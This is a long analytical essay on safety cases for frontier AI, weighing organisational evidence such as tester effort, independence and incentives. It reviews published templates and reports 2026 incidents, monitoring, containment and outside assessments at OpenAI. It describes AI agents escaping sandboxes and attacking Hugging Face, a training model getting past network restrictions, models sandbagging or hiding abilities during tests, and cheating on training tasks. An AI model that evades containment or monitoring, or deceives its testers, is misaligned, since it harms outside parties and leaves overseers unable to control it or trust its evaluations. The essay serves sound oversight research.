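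Safety case methods mainly offer a technical remedy for a weak testing team, which is to show a margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model fails even those, the conclusion would hold even if the testers had missed a good deal. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, has a large margin. A margin reduces how much the assessor needs to know about the testers, but a developer can use it only while its model is far from dangerous.

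Clymer and colleagues address economic factors mostly outside the safety case. They recommend that regulators read it alongside a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous, and that regulators fund those experts so that at least as much effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. This approach requires funding and model access for the experts, but it doesn't require the developer to describe its own incentives honestly.

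Buhl and colleagues distinguish a company's safety framework, which is its company-wide policy for managing risk, from a safety case, which concerns one system. A developer can cite its framework in the case, but besides showing that it followed the policy, it must explain why doing so makes this system safe enough. For instance, if the policy allows release whenever a model scores below some threshold, the developer must justify that threshold in the case.

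They also sort the obstacles to using safety cases into "technical" ones, about what a case contains, and "institutional" ones, about who reviews it and how. The technical list includes building agreement on methods, which is a social process, and deciding how good a safety case must be, which is the value judgement that Rudner described. The labels work well for dividing up the tasks, but "technical" here does not mean "free of social questions".

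One of Buhl and colleagues' sample objectives shows why organisational evidence is hard to leave out. Under it, the risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in 10 million chance each year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the formula for failure-free testing, a developer would need about 46 million years of operation without such an event to show directly, with 99 per cent confidence, that the risk is below that threshold. The developer has to argue instead from what the model cannot do, and that argument depends on how thoroughly people tested the model's capabilities. Buhl and colleagues offer the threshold only as an illustration. Goemans and colleagues stated theirs in words because they thought nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical one for frontier AI.

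### The running example in the cyber template

The template by Goemans and colleagues is the most detailed of the three AI proposals, so it best shows where facts about testers enter a safety case. It works through a scenario in which a model helps a person with some technical training to attack critical infrastructure. The running example, a model that attacks a network unaided, needs a different scenario and fully automated tests, but the other steps are much the same.

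| Step | What the argument relies on | How the template treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Watch for new kinds of attack and withdraw the model if necessary | The company's speed, and its willingness to lose revenue | Written procedures are evidence; incentives against a shutdown are a defeater |
| Choose which attacks to consider | The analysts' knowledge, and the independence of whoever checks them | Outside validation is evidence |
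| Choose the test tasks | Independence from commercial pressure | Pressure is a defeater; outside validation is a reply to it |
| Set the pass mark | The effort spent on finding out how people of different skill perform | Experiments and expert estimates are evidence |
| Decide how to run the tests | The judgement of the people consulted | Expert input is evidence |
| Run and score the tests | Care, and an independent check for mistakes | Independent review is evidence |
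| Draw out what the model can do | The testers' effort, skill and time | Transcripts, further training of the model and audits of the company are evidence |
| Rule out any other way of missing an ability | How thoroughly somebody has thought about it | An assumption without evidence |

The testers' effort, independence or time matters at nearly every step. The main exception is the score itself, and even there the template calls for an independent review to rule out material errors. The evidence need not be mostly social, though, because at each step a developer can supply technical evidence that reduces the need to trust anyone, such as an experiment on the tasks or a transcript of the elicitation. Goemans and colleagues describe audits of the company as more indirect evidence than documentation of the elicitation, which seems right.

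They consider elicitation inadequate if it is worse than what the attacker could foreseeably manage, and their definitions give each attacker a budget of money and time. A person with some technical training has up to $1,000 and several weeks, while a well-resourced state has between $10 million and $1 billion, and years. If an expert team spends two days on elicitation, that might match several weeks of a beginner's work, but it clearly falls short of what a state could do. An assessor who learns that the team spent only two days can therefore ask the developer to narrow its claim to weaker attackers.

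The template has no separate entry for the launch date. It places commercial pressure under the choice of test tasks, the incentive to keep a model on the market under the company's promise to withdraw it, and the audit that covers incentives under elicitation. In the running example, management's choice of launch date could affect all three steps and the independent review. Someone who checks each step separately could miss this shared cause.

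A second weakness is that every claim in the template is either true or false. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest attaching probabilities in later work. The limitation matters particularly for organisational evidence, which usually makes a claim somewhat less likely without refuting it. For example, if a team tested in a hurry, the claim "The testers did not miss anything important" is less likely but still plausible. An assessor limited to true or false has to either accept the claim and ignore the hurry, or reject it and discard a test that provided some evidence.

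The promise to respond to new kinds of attack is probably the weakest part of the argument. Its evidence includes a procedure for revising the safety case and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues note that a company will have strong incentives not to use the most extreme measures, but they leave this problem to whoever writes a full case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* makes the formal objection that this branch rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. That gap matters because the missing argument would have to explain why a company with an emergency procedure will follow it when doing so is expensive. A developer could offer a record of past withdrawals, or a contract that lets an outside party order one.

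Organisational evidence is also limited because a model that deliberately does badly on a test, known as sandbagging, could fool an honest team with plenty of time. Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely for the models of 2024. As a check, they propose training the model further on worked examples, because they think a scheming model could keep an ability hidden through such training only after a sudden, large jump in its capabilities. Watching how a family of models improves with scale may give some evidence against such a jump. If the team was careful, it probably ran the check, but an assessor needs evidence about models to judge whether the check works.

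### York's two broader proposals

Habli and colleagues propose the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument. Its top level is an ethical argument, which mainly claims that the system distributes benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy fairly among everyone it affects. Below that is an argument about the whole system in its physical, social and organisational setting, and at the bottom are arguments about particular models. Habli and colleagues recast the four arguments from Clymer and colleagues as a pattern for general-purpose models. Those arguments had been the core of a safety case, but here they form one module of a larger one.

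The ethics argument gives economic factors a role that they don't have in the cyber template. It includes the claim that no group bears risk from the system without any benefit, so if a developer profits from an early launch while other people would suffer most of the harm from an attack, somebody has to justify that arrangement. The developer's profit therefore bears on whether the risk is acceptable, while in the cyber template commercial pressure bears on whether the test tasks are any good. A full case would need to address both, because a company could share the benefits of its model fairly and still have rushed the tests.

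Habli and colleagues describe organisations that use AI, such as hospitals and ferry operators, in more detail than other organisations. In one example, intensive care nurses give drugs through a drip. The official procedure requires a written prescription first, but in an emergency, or when a doctor is too busy to write one, the nurse may go ahead on the understanding that the prescription will follow. An AI system that refused to act without a prescription on file would follow the rules but could delay urgent treatment. An engineer who knew only the official procedure would miss this hazard, and testing the model against that procedure would not reveal it.

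In another example, researchers trained a model to recommend doses of a drug that raises blood pressure in patients with sepsis. A sudden large change in dose can seriously harm a patient. On the same 2,160 cases, clinicians made such a change 3 per cent of the time and the model recommended one 35 per cent of the time. After the researchers altered the training to penalise sudden changes, the model's rate fell to 8 per cent. This is evidence that knowledge of how a treatment harms patients can improve a model. But that knowledge is medical, so the example doesn't show whether facts about the developer's staff or finances improve a safety case. Nobody compared the result with what a more narrowly technical team would have found, either.

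The testers in the running example fit less obviously into the BIG argument, because none of its main modules is about a developer's testing team. Its claims about transparency can cover how a developer built a model and chose its data, and its evidence for general-purpose models includes independent audits. The two days of elicitation would most naturally go into a confidence argument. Richard Hawkins, who helped to devise confidence arguments in 2011, co-wrote the BIG argument, which attaches them at the same marked points. One of these points, for example, leads to the reasons for believing that analysts have found all the hazardous scenarios. As long as someone reads the confidence argument, it is a sensible place for facts about testers.

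*Clear, Compelling Arguments* looks at what the developer did over the system's history. It mainly criticises AI safety cases for trying to justify a release on the grounds that final tests found no problems. The York researchers contrast this with aviation, where careful decisions throughout design make an aircraft safe and tests are only one part of the argument. Their example covers two hazardous events, a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and a model pretending to share its developers' aims. For each, the developer has to show what it did during development, at deployment and afterwards.

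For a dangerous ability, this would mean recording what the developer removed from the training data, which safeguards it then added, and which manager accepted the remaining risk. In the running example, naming that manager would show whether the person who accepted two days of elicitation was also responsible for meeting the launch date. It also makes management decisions part of the safety argument without requiring anyone to judge the company's character in general.

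The York researchers disagree most directly with others in the field about organisational culture. They say that a 2025 paper from the UK AI Security Institute, by Benjamin Hilton and others, implies that arguments from organisational and training culture are relevant only to systems with low capability. They suggest instead that the more capable a system is, the more it needs a safe organisation around it. These positions are compatible if one is about whether good culture is enough and the other is about whether it is needed. Good habits might be enough to justify releasing a weak model, because little could go wrong, while a powerful model might need those habits and much more. As the York paper presents the disagreement, neither side offers data on how often culture made a difference.

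The York example itself includes little about organisations. Its branches cover stages of the system's life but not who had the authority to stop work, and its evidence comes from published research, not a particular company's records. The criticism is therefore better developed than the alternative, but it rests on a reading of the literature. The paper reports that none of the work on AI safety cases had gone through formal peer review, and it lists 13 documents as illustrations, which can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

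Their objection to risk cases is weaker. They point out that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea, and that its inventors meant risk cases to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. But a risk case may still be a good reply to a safety case even if it is a poor substitute for one. The more serious difficulty is that a paid opponent may produce a long list of objections to justify the fee, and the regulator then has to decide which of them matter.

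### The criticism that AI safety is framed too technically

Some critics think that adding organisational evidence to these methods would not be enough, because the methods describe the problem in the wrong terms. Habli and colleagues make this argument about the word "capability". Google DeepMind, for example, has defined one dangerous capability as significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biological threats. This seems to describe a property of the model, but the harm also requires a person with the motive and materials to hurt others, and a society in which such a person can acquire both. Habli and colleagues conclude that the model does not produce the harm on its own, and that a safety case should separate the model's contribution from that of its surroundings.

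This is correct about harm, but it doesn't show that tests of a model are misguided. Dynamite also needs someone to light it, but a chemist can still measure how much energy it releases. Habli and colleagues accept a similar point. They say that some behaviours of frontier models, such as hiding abilities during tests, are worrying in any context, and that developers should make sure models don't have them. They mainly object to developers doing only this.

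Roel Dobbe made a broader version of the argument in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), his response to the International AI Safety Report. Dobbe, who like Leveson works in system safety, wants developers and governments to integrate non-technical factors into safety work instead of adding them afterwards. In a safety case, developers might ask, while designing the capability tests, how a short deadline could make each one misleading, rather than finish the tests and then attach a page about the company's values.

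Dobbe's response draws on experience with other software-based systems, not a new study of AI developers. The same is broadly true of the York papers, which include examples, some with measurements, but don't compare broad and narrow safety cases for the same system. Supporters of narrow cases have no such comparison either. Buhl and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases of any kind work, though they report that most practitioners consider them effective. It is easier for practitioners to judge whether writing a case helped them think than to know which accidents it prevented.

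The two camps agree more than their criticisms suggest. Habli and colleagues quote a 2025 report in which the UK AI Security Institute says that safety cases for frontier AI should cover more than the technical system. The template by Goemans and colleagues, some of whom worked at that institute, already depends on audits, outside reviewers and emergency procedures. The camps still disagree about whether organisational facts like these should shape the argument from the start or support it at particular points.

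### Why someone might still want a narrow argument

The best reason to keep a safety case narrow is that other people can check it. Suppose a developer claims that training its model on 500 solved examples didn't help it solve new attack tasks. A reviewer with access to the model can repeat the training and check the result. If the developer claims to have a strong safety culture, the reviewer can interview staff and read old incident reports, but two competent reviewers may easily reach different conclusions. The advantage is smaller for reviewers without that access, who have to take both claims largely on trust.

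A narrow argument also limits what a company can gain from its reputation. Buhl and colleagues want reviewers to presume that a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise, and they don't accept a good process as a substitute for a safe outcome. So a famous laboratory would have to produce the same results as an unknown one. If organisational evidence counts in a company's favour, the companies with the best-written policies will benefit most, and they may not be the ones that test most carefully.

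Because of that danger, an assessor could treat good and bad organisational evidence differently, letting evidence of haste trigger more tests but never letting evidence of care replace any. This cautious rule protects her from being charmed by a developer. However, it means that the only benefit a developer gets within the review from improving its organisation is fewer demands for extra tests. It also ignores the effect of tester quality, which makes a pass from a careful team much stronger evidence than a pass from a rushed one. An assessor who never gives credit for care will therefore sometimes delay a safe and useful system.

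Narrow arguments can also help researchers decide what to work on. Clymer and colleagues rate 16 arguments on how soon developers could use them, how strong they could be and whether they would still work for much more powerful systems. None gets full marks on all three. Arguments from capability tests rate well on strength but poorly for powerful systems, which will probably have some of the abilities the tests look for. The ratings are four people's judgements, not measurements, but they point to specific problems. For example, nobody understands very well when further training fails to bring out an ability, and a researcher can design an experiment to study that. A finding that the developer's culture is inadequate is more likely to help a board of directors than a researcher.

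The narrow argument for inability includes the claim that the testers can compete with attackers, and that claim needs support. A safety case that leaves out organisational evidence still relies on the claim, but makes it harder to see what supports it.

Adding a "safety culture" branch to a safety case may not help much. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating culture as a component that engineers can inspect, approve and replace while leaving the rest alone. Culture doesn't work that way, because it affects how people choose the tasks, whether they report a strange result and what they write in the safety case. If an auditor approves the culture branch, readers may assume they can ignore culture in the rest of the argument.

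The warning makes a template hard to design. Giving culture its own section may suggest that it matters only there, but without one, nobody may be responsible for examining it. In the running example, a reviewer could avoid both problems by recording the launch date once and linking it to every step it might have affected, though it would turn out not to matter for some of them. She would then ask for the evidence each step needs, such as the experiment on the tasks, the full elicitation transcripts and the name of someone outside the company who can order a withdrawal.

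## What AI company policies, incidents and outside reviews show

Researchers designed most of the safety case methods for AI, but companies are beginning to write their own. OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after its models had broken out of their test environments that summer. The company now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader, often another program, rewards the attempts that succeed. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard.

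### People in the technical safeguards

OpenAI divides its advice into technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of incidents. But The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and a fuller account by 卜, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describe three technical safeguards that all depend on what staff do.

| Safeguard | What the software does | What people have to do |
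|---|---|---|
| Alignment training, which discourages unwanted behaviour | AI agents look for training tasks that a model could win by cheating | Review the training data by hand |
| Containment, which keeps a model inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment | Several barriers surround the model, and nobody can alter the records of what it did | Keep attacking the barriers and repair the gaps |
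| Monitoring, which looks for misbehaviour during a run | Suspicious actions set off alerts, and the run pauses if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time | Answer the alerts and decide which are real |

With the automatic pause, training stops if the person on call is asleep, so OpenAI has to assume less about its staff. In the same way, external protection on a railway can make up for a power supply of unknown quality. But OpenAI still has to assume that whoever acknowledges an alert looks at it properly.

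An earlier rule partly deals with this. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expected teams to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was a false alarm. If staff had to review 100 such alerts a day and each took the full 30 minutes, the work would take 50 hours a day, more than six people can do in eight-hour shifts. A monitor designed to miss very little will usually raise more false alarms, and an overworked team may start to dismiss alerts without reading them. A safety case that reports only how many dangerous actions the monitor flags therefore omits whether there are enough staff to review the alerts, which the safeguard depends on.

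Under the operational guidelines, a colleague of the training team also looks for holes in the safety case and separately estimates the risk in a dissent report, and the team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors must get enough access to check the case, and the team needs a plan for pausing every affected run if someone finds a problem that might invalidate the case.

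Three vetoes, like tests, can all fail for the same reason. If all the reviewers read the same summary and it omits a fatal flaw, the second and third vetoes add no protection against it.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the senior managers responsible for a run, such as the head of research, are also responsible for its safety case, and that OpenAI wants their performance reviews to reflect this. One person could therefore be responsible for finishing a run and also help decide whether it may start. The performance reviews give that person a reason to take safety seriously, but an assessor would want to know what else the reviews reward.

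OpenAI presents these rules as best practices that reflect what it has learned so far. A safety case that relied on them would also have to argue that they work. Dissent reports might reveal most serious flaws or hardly any, and OpenAI could find out by planting flaws and counting how many are reported.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, plans a different review of training data. It will check a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training against Claude's constitution, its published principles for the model. The check is meant to find glaring inconsistencies that Claude itself can detect, and the company will describe the process in its Risk Reports. Using a model avoids the problem of tired or hurried reviewers but creates a new shared weakness, because Claude may overlook the flaws that its own training gave it.

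### From training to release

The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, covers a model's research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI mainly relies on containment. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, employees can later give a model much wider access to the internet and the company's code and internal messages, so OpenAI then relies more on alignment and monitoring.

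Evidence from one stage of a model's development and use may not carry over to the next. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually gave up when a barrier stopped them, but this one often kept trying. OpenAI's existing tests hadn't revealed this, and staff discovered it only during limited internal use. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, improved the model and its monitoring, and then let some employees use it again.

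The failed technical assumption was that tests designed for shorter tasks could stand in for tests of long ones. A reviewer might have questioned that from the test plan alone. But OpenAI learned what the model did on long tasks because it had restricted access, watched what happened and was willing to stop, so much of the new technical evidence came from an organisational precaution.

OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. IT之家 reports that it is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't written its own off switch. People still have to give the instruction. On 20 September, a model in training got past network restrictions and reached the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* says that monitoring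 flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began looking at the alert three minutes later. That took up to 18 minutes, about 30 times as long as the shutdown, not counting the time needed to reach a decision. To estimate how much harm a runaway model could do, an assessor would have to know who can order a stop and how readily they do it.

OpenAI's leaders have the authority to release a model. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The leaders can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. A safety case that cites the group's review should therefore also state what the group recommended and whether the leaders agreed.

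OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Californian act requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their internal governance and how they assess catastrophic risks. The EU code has a separate commitment on responsibility for risk, which includes promoting a healthy risk culture. Developers must therefore document their governance under both, but neither includes guidance on how much a finding about culture should change anyone's confidence in a test.

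OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's released models. For the risk that a model evades oversight, it also covers some models that the company uses only internally. One on-call team could matter to the training safety case, the rules for internal use and the legal framework. If the company halves that team, someone has to notice that all three documents need revising.

### Competitors and the threshold

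Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with a High level of dangerous capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Deciding what is sufficient is a value judgement of the kind Rudner described, and it can depend on what competitors do. The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

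A company can defend such a clause by arguing that attackers who can already get help elsewhere gain less from one more model. In Jeffrey's terms, the rival's release reduces the loss *L* that the company would cause by wrongly treating its own model as safe. If that loss falls from ten times the benefit of releasing the model to twice the benefit, the probability of safety that the company needs before release falls from about 91 to 67 per cent, even though its model and test results have not changed.

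The argument has a weakness when several companies use it. Suppose the first unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a major attack by one percentage point, and each later model adds 0.2 points. Five more companies could each call their contribution small, yet together they would add as much risk as the first. A company could make its use of the clause easier to defend by keeping its safeguards stricter than the rival's and publishing the comparison.

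A rival's release also puts commercial pressure on a company, because customers may leave. This gives the company more reason to launch quickly, but no reason to think the launch is less dangerous. An assessor who learns only that a developer relaxed a safeguard after a competitor's release can't tell whether the developer was responding to this pressure or to a change in the risk from attackers. British law deals with a similar problem by ignoring a company's ability to pay for safety, but OpenAI wrote its own policy on responding to rivals' releases.

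According to Help Net Security, OpenAI says its new security standards have caused significant costs and delays to research, and that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the models it covers. In InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (December 2026), OpenAI says it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, propose common standards so that more careful companies don't fall behind.

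These pauses are useful evidence on whether a company will follow an emergency procedure when doing so is against its interests, which the cyber template left open. OpenAI stopped internal use of its long-running model, paused some training for two weeks in the summer, and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident. It said it paused training in the summer because its standards must stay ahead of the growing risks of developing and testing models. But all three stops affected research or internal use, so they are weaker evidence that the company would withdraw a product that millions of people pay for. Two of them also came when outsiders were paying close attention.

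Altman and Brockman want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. They suggest basing those levels on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, along with other evaluations. A model that gives the actual next words an average probability of one quarter (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 4, and lower scores are better. Perplexity is a highly technical measurement, but InfoCom reports that OpenAI's published scores come from internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and that they miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Until outsiders can repeat the measurement, a regulator who used OpenAI's score would have to trust the people who calculated it.

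### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are systems that can work on their own for a long time. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns for public oversight of OpenAI, counts more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. According to IT之家, OpenAI concluded from the incident that it couldn't rely on sandboxes alone to contain a highly capable model. It then rebuilt its research systems so that frontier models in training have no live connection to the internet.

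The technical assumption that failed was that the sandbox would contain the agents. Not For Private Gain stresses the human decisions involved, including how closely to supervise an untested model and how quickly to resume testing after a partial repair. The group says that the agents crashed a service they had compromised and that OpenAI rebuilt it. The agents later found another way out. The group has a reason to emphasise these decisions, because it wants state attorneys general to enforce commitments that OpenAI made to them about such matters. Even so, people had to make these decisions, and a test of the sandbox couldn't have shown how staff would respond to a breach at the weekend.

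*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times report, connected the incident to a deadline. The reporters write that two employees had emailed top executives months earlier, worried that nobody was monitoring the newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw the messages, so this part is fairly solid. Their broader claim, that OpenAI habitually neglected security, relies on outside security researchers and unnamed employees.

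A later technical experiment gives the employees' warning some support. OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with its new monitoring switched on. Business Today reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they had broken into Hugging Face. If the result is right, better monitoring would have given people more than a day to intervene before the break-in. But OpenAI ran the experiment itself, and it had designed the monitoring after learning what the agents did, which made their activity easier to detect. The September incident is a better test because the monitoring raised an alert during a new event, though that is only one case and OpenAI reported it too.

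An assessor in June 2026 could have discovered the gap without the emails by asking who was watching the agents during tests and what would happen if they got out. If she had known about the emails, she would have had reason to ask these questions first and to distrust vague answers. She might also have been able to judge how long the gap was likely to last, since executives who wouldn't delay a test to add monitoring one month probably wouldn't do so the next.

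The two employees look prescient in hindsight, but the public record mostly leaves out warnings about problems that never occurred, as it does in accident inquiries that cite ignored memos. The company has most of the material needed to count those warnings.

Comparing companies is also hard. Frenkel and colleagues report that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed incidents in which their models left test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. A deadline at OpenAI can't explain all of these incidents, though every AI company may be under similar pressure. Testers at Anthropic and OpenAI had both assumed that a test environment was closed when it wasn't, and neither company found out in time.

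OpenAI has the largest known number of worrying incidents, about a dozen. That may reflect worse security, as some experts in the report believe. It may also reflect how hard each company has looked for incidents. A company with 20 incidents that finds 60 per cent of them would report 12, while one with 40 that finds 10 per cent would report four. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) notes that OpenAI has spent months reviewing its agents' past activity and notifying the organisations they affected. An assessor who penalised every disclosure would discourage companies from doing this.

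David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and explained his reasons in an essay in October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture, not a missing rule, and said that rushing from launch to launch left too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's view deserves weight because he knew how staff produced the reports, but a general complaint about haste doesn't identify which of them reached a wrong conclusion. An assessor could use it to decide which tests to repeat, starting with those finished closest to a launch.

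### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the Hugging Face incident. METR is a non-profit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

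Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies. They say Korbak tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation, and Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material with outsiders. They say Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the company to end that access when she no longer needed it, but later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. They deny leaking a story about OpenAI's models to the press.

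The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces posts in which Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

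OpenAI denies this. In a statement quoted at length in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a serious breach of trust that the letter didn't mention. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for doing so, and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. The company declined to argue about the details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

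The public record doesn't settle which account is right. In its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), OpenAI asks staff to report misconduct and safety concerns that others aren't addressing, and lists an attempt to dismiss someone as a possible form of retaliation. But the policy excludes honest performance management, so the dispute depends on the company's motive. It would help to know how OpenAI has treated employees who mishandled similar information but hadn't criticised the company. In the blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reports that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers. That shows how much trust the company had lost, but those commentators hadn't seen the investigation.

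Whichever account of the dismissals is true, remaining employees who believe that talking to outsiders is dangerous will do it less, so their silence becomes weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Suppose three people know about a serious problem and each decides independently whether to mention it. If each would normally have an 80 per cent chance of speaking, the chance that all three stay silent is less than 1 per cent. If fear halves each person's chance of speaking to 40 per cent, the chance that all three stay silent rises to about 22 per cent.

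This matters for second-order regulation, which depends on regulators hearing what engineers say about one another, and for OpenAI's dissent reports. An employee who fears for her job may fill a report with small objections and leave out the one that would stop the run.

The letter writers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI had not done so by mid-November, when it named METR as one of its new outside assessors. But critics thought the arrangement was too narrow.

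### Assessors inside the company

In September Altman had said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's promise to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like that of employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which came out on 16 November 2026, names four organisations for a first round. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

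- Apollo Research will send a team of six for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can choose its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a broader survey. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the monitoring.
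- Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It can't publish results about models that the company uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

thezvi welcomes all four assessments but argues that they fall well short of Altman's pledge. They are short, the assessors can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which employees they can speak to. None of them has the task of checking whether the company follows its own safety rules. OpenAI can reply that nobody has yet standardised this kind of access, and that it agreed on terms with each assessor while also having to protect confidential information. Both points are reasonable, but a narrow scope still limits what a good result can support. If METR finds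 nothing alarming in one training run, that is evidence about that run, and much less about the next one.

Money and business ties can also affect independence. thezvi cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. A firm that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though turning down such a large sum suggests that Goodfire values something else more. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest. An assessor that refuses payment still needs the company's permission to see unreleased models, and may hesitate to publish findings that would lose it future access.

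Testers' independence is mostly social evidence about technical evidence. It affects how hard they look and whether readers learn what they found. The second effect can matter more than the quality of the tests. Suppose an outside team has the careful team's 5 per cent miss rate from the running example, but the company removes one in five bad findings without trace. A dangerous model would then get a clean report 24 per cent of the time: 5 per cent from the team's misses and 19 per cent from the company's removals. With the same starting probability of 0.2, a model with a clean report would have a 5.9 per cent chance of having the ability, compared with 1.3 per cent if the team could publish everything. If the team never missed the ability but the company still removed a fifth of bad findings, the chance would be about 5 per cent.

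Publication terms therefore deserve as much attention as test methods. Apollo's terms with OpenAI are fairly good. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

The rule about conversations with staff is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal, which is weak evidence that the statement was unfavourable. Suppose OpenAI refused to confirm one in ten favourable statements and half of the unfavourable ones. A refusal would then make the odds that the statement was unfavourable five times higher. But nobody knows the real rates,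 and a company may have a good reason to keep a harmless fact secret, so readers should be careful about treating a refusal as an admission.

The three former employees see the new terms as a retreat, and told thezvi's readers and others that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. Their dispute with the company gives them a motive to think so, but they also know better than most outsiders what an assessor would need to see. Some of their criticism could be tested if METR or Apollo stated in its report which records it asked for and didn't get.

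Full transcripts and repeated tests would make independence matter less, but outsiders can rarely get either for unreleased models. Even with both, they would not know what the company did with the results. Transluce and OpenAI hope to carry out a second assessment, lasting about eight weeks, in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how alignment test results affect release decisions.
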